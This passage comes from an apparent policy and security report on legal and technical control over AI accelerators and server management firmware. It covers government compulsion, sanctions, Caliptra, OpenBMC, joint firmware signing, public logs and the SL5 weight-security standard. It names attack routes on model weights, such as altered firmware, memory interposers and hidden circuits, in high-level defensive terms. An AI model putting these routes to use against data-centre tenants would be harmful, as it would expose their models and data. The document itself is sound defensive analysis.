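A tenant who checked the GPU's attestation report would then find firmware that was not on NVIDIA's list of approved versions. To hide the change, the government would have to make NVIDIA publicly approve the firmware or return a false result from its verification service. Such an order would be much harder to defend than the one against Apple, because it would require NVIDIA to deceive its customers rather than only unlock a device. A court would probably take the compelled-speech objection more seriously.

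No such order for an AI accelerator is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because FISA orders are secret and Britain refused for almost two years to confirm its notice to Apple.

### A foreign data-centre owner told to give access

The government of the country where a data centre is located has the most direct power over it. It can order local staff to log in to the BMCs, send police to remove the drives, or take over the site. Local law determines what procedure it must follow, but neither the chip's US designer nor a tenant in Europe can physically prevent these actions. Confidential computing would protect data in use to some extent, but not against a state that installs an interposer on the memory.

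The US government's legal power depends on who owns the site. If a US cloud company runs it, the CLOUD Act clearly covers the data the company controls. If a foreign company owns it but also does business in the United States, a US court may have jurisdiction over that company. The Act was written with such cases in mind, since its rules on challenges mention foreign providers. It is arguable how much US business is enough, and whether a landlord that rents out only space and power "controls" what is on its tenants' servers.

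China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts or police any data stored in China without official approval. A US order to hand over data from a data centre in Shanghai could therefore force its operator to break either US or Chinese law. A US judge would weigh the conflict but might still order disclosure.

An order to hand over data also differs from an order to change a server. The CLOUD Act does not clearly authorize making a foreign operator install altered firmware or leave a BMC account open for US agents. A section 702 directive might require more active help, but the law was meant for providers that the US government can compel in practice. British and Australian notices can in principle reach companies abroad, but would be hard to enforce against a company with no local staff or property.

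No government is publicly known to have compelled a data-centre owner to give it access to AI accelerators through their firmware or management controllers.

### A vendor told to stop updates under sanctions

Of the three cases, this has the firmest legal basis. If the United States put a foreign cloud company under full blocking sanctions, NVIDIA, AMI and Dell could not lawfully provide it with new firmware, replacement parts or technical advice without a licence from the Treasury.

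Refusing updates works slowly, but withdrawing a service the customer's machines rely on could work faster. If NVIDIA also refused to verify the sanctioned company's GPUs, tenants who require attestation from NVIDIA's service might leave at once. Other tenants could still verify the GPUs on their own, but only if the GPUs ran firmware whose approved values NVIDIA had already published.

It is arguable whether a vendor would have to prevent the sanctioned company from getting updates by other means. NVIDIA distributes its GPU drivers publicly, and a reseller in another country could pass on a firmware package with its signatures still valid. A vendor would break the law by knowingly helping, but it may not be able to stop every copy.

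It is unclear whether the US president could order a vendor to disable chips already in use. The emergency powers law includes the words "direct and compel" and covers the use of property in which a foreigner has an interest. A government lawyer might argue that this lets the president order a vendor to send a disabling update. The vendor could reply that the law is about transactions and that the chips are outside US jurisdiction. The order would also achieve little without a remote disable function, because the chips' owner could decline to install the update.

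No government is publicly known to have specifically ordered a vendor to stop firmware updates for AI accelerators. The closest precedent from a chip vendor came in December 2022, when users in Russia lost access to Intel's driver downloads after the company had suspended business there. No government order is known to have caused this, and Intel restored access within weeks, citing its warranty obligations.

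## Ways to limit what any one party can do

Technical defences can make it much harder for any one company, or any one government with power over it, to read or alter a tenant's work on its own. Most of them require a second party's agreement or leave evidence that someone else will see. No technical defence can make a vendor keep supplying updates or stop an operator from unplugging a machine.

### Restricting the BMC

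An isolated management network mainly limits outsiders, who can no longer reach the BMC's login page. If the operator also blocks outgoing traffic, a hidden function in the BMC's firmware cannot contact its author. Neither measure reduces the operator's own control over the BMC.

Isolation is also hard to maintain. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND describes classified US networks that automatically test whether they are still cut off from the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred on such networks about 300 times a year.

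An operator can reduce the damage from a break-in by turning off BMC functions it doesn't need, such as IPMI, the remote console, the virtual USB drive and the internal channel from the host. Without the remote console, however, a technician may have to visit a server that fails to start. The operator could also require two administrators to approve any firmware change, which would restrain a dishonest employee but not the company itself.

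### OpenBMC

OpenBMC is open-source BMC firmware based on Linux. Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, started it, and the Linux Foundation has hosted the shared project since 2018. Anyone can read the code, search it for hidden functions and write fixes. If a commercial supplier such as AMI went bankrupt or had to stop its updates, its customers would still depend on it for this work, whereas OpenBMC users could do it themselves.

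Most servers run only BMC firmware signed by the server's builder, so an operator who repairs the code must still wait for the builder to release a signed version before installing it. HPE gives buyers of some servers a way to take control of which firmware the BMC runs. Even then, the BMC chip's permanent start-up code comes from the chip's maker, usually ASPEED.

Open code can still contain serious flaws, such as the login flaw that runZero reported in 2026. The public code also doesn't show what a builder has added to its own version.

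### Independent review under SAFE

Most firmware is closed, so buyers need someone else to examine it. According to Microsoft, cloud companies used to hire reviewers individually, and only the company that arranged a review benefited from it. In 2023, Microsoft and Google helped set up a shared scheme called SAFE within the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops common designs for data-centre hardware. A device maker gives its firmware to an approved outside reviewer, who examines it and publishes a short report. The report includes a fingerprint of the reviewed firmware, which a buyer can compare with the firmware on its own machines.

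*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that a SAFE review shows only that someone reviewed a device using a standard method. The review does not give a pass or fail result, so buyers have to read the findings. In January 2026, the Open Compute Project added specific requirements for each type of device under the name S.O.L.I.D., according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

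SAFE makes it harder for a firmware maker to hide a harmful function in an ordinary release. A reviewer could still miss a well-disguised function, and every update needs a new review. The maker could also send one customer a special version that no reviewer has seen.

### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Caliptra is a small security processor that chip designers can build into a larger chip as its root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, publishes Caliptra's circuit design and firmware. The *Caliptra* specification covers data-centre processors, GPUs, network cards and drives. Version 2.0 extended it to BMCs and power supplies, among other parts.

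#### What it measures

Caliptra's basic job is to keep a reliable record of what a chip has started. In passive mode, it works as follows.

1. Caliptra and the main chip's permanent code are among the first things to run after power-on.
2. The main chip's code calculates a fingerprint of the first piece of firmware, called a measurement, and stores it in Caliptra before running that firmware.
3. Each piece of firmware does the same for the next.
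4. When a verifier asks, Caliptra signs the measurements with a key unique to that chip.

Caliptra's permanent code can store only eight measurements before Caliptra's firmware starts. If the chip exceeds that number, attestation has to stay off until the next full restart, so that Caliptra never signs an incomplete record.

The record also covers settings. Debug access is especially important because it can let an operator read a tenant's unencrypted data, so a chip gets a different identity when debug access is on.

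Caliptra 1.0 provided only identity and measurement (Bryankel, 2025, *Caliptra 2.1*). The newer subsystem mode can also refuse firmware. A BMC or similar part delivers the firmware, Caliptra checks it, and the main chip runs it only if Caliptra approves. A hijacked BMC could still prevent the chip from starting by withholding the firmware.

#### An identity the vendor cannot copy

Each chip's identity comes from a secret seed in its fuses. Anyone who recorded the seed at the factory, including the vendor, could later impersonate the chip and sign false attestation reports.

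Caliptra lets the chip's owner add its own random data in two 16-byte slots. At the next restart, the chip combines this data with the factory seed to produce a new identity, which someone who knows only the seed cannot calculate. The owner then trusts only the new identity.

The owner must register this identity over a connection that nobody can tamper with, because a thief who has the seed could otherwise register a false one. The slots are also permanent, so a second-hand buyer may find both full.

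#### Who can audit it

Anyone can examine the published design. NCC Group (2023), an approved SAFE reviewer, tested the permanent code and firmware and published a report. Its reviewers consulted the circuit design when needed, but the audit did not explicitly cover it.

The four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Any three can therefore make a change, and no single company can make or block one.

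#### Which chips have it

Companies that support Caliptra are easier to find than chips that contain it. ASPEED built it into the AST2700, the successor to its widely used AST2600 BMC chip. AMD said it planned to start using Caliptra in its products in 2026. NVIDIA helped found the project, but a given NVIDIA GPU may not contain it. The H100 was already in production when the founders announced Caliptra in October 2022.

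Buyers can check for themselves whether a chip contains Caliptra, because the specification requires the vendor to give each chip a certificate named "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID". A buyer who cannot find this certificate should not assume that the chip has Caliptra.

#### What stays closed around it

The specification does not cover fitting Caliptra into a manufactured chip, physical protection, factory initialisation, or certification. Chip designers do that work in private.

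The rest of the chip can also remain closed. If NVIDIA added Caliptra to a GPU, the GPU System Processor would still run NVIDIA's firmware and have access to the model weights. Caliptra could report that firmware's fingerprint, but the fingerprint would not show whether the firmware copies the weights.

The record also depends on the main chip sending Caliptra accurate measurements. The specification lists false measurements as a threat but gives no countermeasure. Caliptra therefore protects well against an outsider who replaces firmware, but much less well against a chip designer who intends to deceive its customers.

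### Signing keys that more than one party holds

If a chip's fuses hold a fingerprint of the owner's key, Caliptra accepts its own firmware only when both the vendor and the owner have signed it. The chip designer decides whether to apply the same rule to the rest of the chip's firmware.

| Signatures required | Who could approve a harmful change alone? | Who could block a repair alone? |
|---|---|---|
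| Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Vendor and owner | Nobody | Either |
| Any two of vendor, owner and independent reviewer | Nobody | Nobody |

Under the last two arrangements, neither a thief with the vendor's key nor a government that controlled only the vendor could produce firmware that the chip would accept. Requiring any two of three signatures gives the best balance, but the chip's start-up code would have to support it, and any two of the parties could still collude.

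The owner of a rented server is usually the operator, so a second signature does not automatically protect the tenant. Caliptra includes the owner's key in its attestation record, so a tenant could insist that an auditor hold that key and then use the record to check that the chip uses it.

### Public logs and independent verifiers

Joint signing doesn't help if both signers secretly agree to sign a special version for one target. A public log makes such a version harder to hide. The vendor adds a fingerprint of every release to a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit without detection. The tenant's verifier then refuses any device whose firmware fingerprint isn't on the list.

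These logs arrange their fingerprints in a tree. Each fingerprint is calculated from the two below it, so the one at the top depends on every entry. To prove that a release is in a log of a million entries, the vendor needs to send only about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. Independent witnesses compare copies of the top fingerprint so the log's operator cannot show one customer a different list.

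Apple has used this method since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process some AI requests from iPhones. Apple logs every software release for these servers, and a phone sends data only to servers running a logged release.

A log would make it much harder for a chip vendor to carry out a secret order, because the vendor would have to publish the special firmware's fingerprint before any tenant's verifier would accept the firmware. But a fingerprint doesn't reveal what the firmware does. The vendor could describe the release as a routine repair, so someone still has to obtain and examine the firmware.

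The choice of verifier also affects how much control NVIDIA has. NVIDIA's attestation service accepts the firmware versions that NVIDIA approves. An independent verifier could accept only logged versions that a reviewer had examined, and could keep approving a GPU after NVIDIA had refused to serve its operator. It would still need NVIDIA's certificates to confirm that the GPU was genuine, unless the owner had registered its own identity for the GPU. Companies are working on ways to divide this trust among several parties. The agenda for a July workshop, NIST (2026), includes a talk by two HPE researchers on "multi-party attestation".

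### What security standards ask of AI developers

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels for protecting model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. SecurityWeek reported that RAND wanted hardware that could decrypt weights for use without letting the decrypted weights out, and that some of its measures could take five years to put in place.

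Developers seem to be far from level 5, the top level. In a talk called *Security*, the head of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025 to prepare for that level, estimated that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3.

In March 2026, the task force published a first draft of a level 5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main requirements for accelerators and firmware are as follows.

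- The accelerator, not the host, must control who can read its memory.
- It must accept only firmware with its manufacturer's signature, even from someone with full control of the host.
- It must prove its identity and firmware to outsiders, and the developer must keep a tamper-evident log of these checks.
- It must encrypt its traffic to other accelerators and resist physical tampering.
- Before accepting a delivery, the developer must test a sample of the chips to confirm that these protections work.

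Current chips do not provide enough protection. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the host processor for some of its protection, and that commercial products are not designed to resist physical attacks. Developers need to demand stronger security features while a chip is still being designed, because most cannot be added later.

The rule requiring the manufacturer's signature stops thieves and operators from installing their own firmware, but it leaves the manufacturer with sole control over changes. The draft partly compensates by putting a physical speed limit on the connection out of the area that holds the weights. It doesn't set a figure, but at 1 megabit a second, 640 gigabytes of weights would take 59 days to leave. The same connection could carry about 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) every second, which is enough for many users. The limit works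 even if the manufacturer's firmware is malicious, as long as someone else controls the limiting device.

Thiergart and colleagues also require two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on every link between sites. An eavesdropper would have to defeat both, but the link fails if either device fails.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special data centres for running finished models. They would use data diodes, which let information travel only one way, and mathematical proofs for the most critical parts. RAND says companies could build them now, but their fixed software and limited connections would suit only a few uses, such as national security and emergency response.

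Government standards are less advanced. In a July 2026 NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson rank altered firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. They recommend hardware roots of trust and confidential computing, but say that AI data centres still lack established standards. The European standards body ETSI has published a specification for the platforms that host AI applications, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

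### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can show that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, whereas a reviewer can miss one. Such proofs used to require years of expert work. The seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years to verify. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI models to make such proofs vastly cheaper by writing them, so that developers can verify much more software.

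Kleppmann explains that a separate checking program examines every step of a proof and rejects the proof if it is invalid, so people don't have to trust the AI model that wrote it. The checker is small enough for people to verify thoroughly.

Firmware would benefit from this method. A proof could have ruled out the memory error in AMI's login code, for example. Caliptra's permanent code is an especially good candidate because it is small and public, and nobody can fix it once the chip is made.

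A proof covers only the properties that someone has stated precisely. For example, a proof might show that a BMC's login code cannot crash with a memory error. The code could still accept messages in the wrong order, or the product could still contain a test key that a developer left in. To rule out those flaws, someone would have to describe the correct behaviour and prove it separately.

Proofs about firmware mainly protect against outside attackers. A vendor could prove that its firmware has no memory errors and still include a function that copies model weights. Only the vendor can prove much about closed-source code, and buyers would also need evidence that their chips run the code that was verified.

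### Worked example: a rented server abroad

Suppose a Dutch company runs a valuable model on eight-GPU servers that it rents in Malaysia. US companies designed the GPUs, built the servers and supplied the BMC firmware, and a Malaysian company operates the site. The US and Malaysian governments have the most direct leverage. Before any protections are added, the operator can read and alter almost everything, and the US companies could do the same through harmful firmware.

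1. The operator isolates the management network, blocks its outgoing traffic and closes the channels between host and BMC. Outside attackers lose their easiest route, and the BMC supplier can no longer contact a hidden function. The operator keeps all its powers.
2. The developer uses confidential computing and releases the key to its weights only after a successful attestation check. Administrators can no longer simply copy the weights, and police who seize the drives get encrypted files. Software flaws and physical attacks on the host's memory could still expose data.
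3. Independent reviewers examine the firmware, and the servers use OpenBMC with keys that the operator controls. The companies that write firmware find it harder to hide a harmful function, and the BMC supplier can no longer block repairs.
4. The GPU requires signatures from both its vendor and an auditor in a third country. A US order to the vendor alone can no longer produce altered firmware that the GPU will accept.
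5. The developer's own verifier accepts only firmware in a public log. A secret agreement between the vendor and the auditor would leave public evidence.
6. A device limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second. Malicious firmware would need weeks to send out a large model, but the operator could remove the device because it is in the operator's building.

With all six defences in place, each party would have the following powers.

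| Party | Read | Alter | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Only through a hidden circuit, or firmware that deceives the auditor; slow to export | By the same routes | Refuse updates, support or certificates |
| Server builder | Only through hardware hidden before delivery | By the same route | Refuse parts and repairs |
| BMC supplier | Little beyond telemetry that the operator shares | Only through a flaw that reviewers missed | Little, because others can repair OpenBMC |
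| Operator | Power use and traffic volume; possibly the model, through a physical attack | BMC firmware and settings; possibly the model's work, through a physical attack | Switch off the server at once |
| US government | What it can compel US companies to obtain, so little without the auditor's help or a hidden circuit | The same | Use sanctions to stop updates, parts and services |
| Malaysian government | Whatever the operator can read; more if it brings specialists and equipment | The same | Order a shutdown or seize the servers |

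The "Deny" column improves least. The developer could keep a second copy of the model in another country, with a different operator, so that no single shutdown would stop its work. But then two operators and two host governments could try to steal the model, and a thief would need only one copy.

The developer could not get this result on an H100 in December 2026. It could arrange the first two defences, the traffic limit and some of the reviews, and could run its own verifier. But the H100 accepts firmware that only NVIDIA has signed, and NVIDIA is not known to keep a public log of the kind described here. NVIDIA could therefore still approve altered GPU firmware by itself, and the US government would keep whatever legal power it has to compel that approval.

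### Costs and objections

Every extra approval can delay a repair. In 2025, fixes for AMI's BMC flaw took more than three months to reach some customers, even with no second signature or outside review. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers now exploit newly published flaws much sooner than they did in 2018. An emergency procedure that let the vendor sign alone would avoid the added delay but restore the power that joint signing was meant to remove.

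Owners who hold their own keys take on new risks. If an owner loses a key whose fingerprint is in the chip's fuses, the chip can never accept new firmware that must be signed with that key. A vendor may refuse warranty repairs on a machine with firmware it didn't supply, and might be unable to test a returned chip without the former owner's signature. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra 2.1 supports transfers of ownership. This should make resale and repair easier if the former owner cooperates.

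Shared designs can also increase dependence on a few suppliers. If processors, GPUs, drives and BMCs all used Caliptra, one flaw in its permanent code could affect all of them. Small firmware suppliers may struggle to pay for repeated reviews, leaving buyers with fewer alternatives. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers for critical parts where possible, but few companies make leading AI accelerators.

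The most basic objection is that open code does not prove what a chip contains. A factory could add a hidden circuit to a chip whose published design is flawless, and the chip could still produce correct signatures and pass every attestation check. A buyer can have a laboratory take some chips apart and compare their circuits with the design, but this destroys the chips.

Sampling works only against widespread tampering. If 1 per cent of the chips in a large delivery have an altered circuit, and the laboratory can always recognise it, testing 100 chips gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If an attacker has altered a single chip in a delivery of 10,000, testing 100 gives a 1 per cent chance of finding it.
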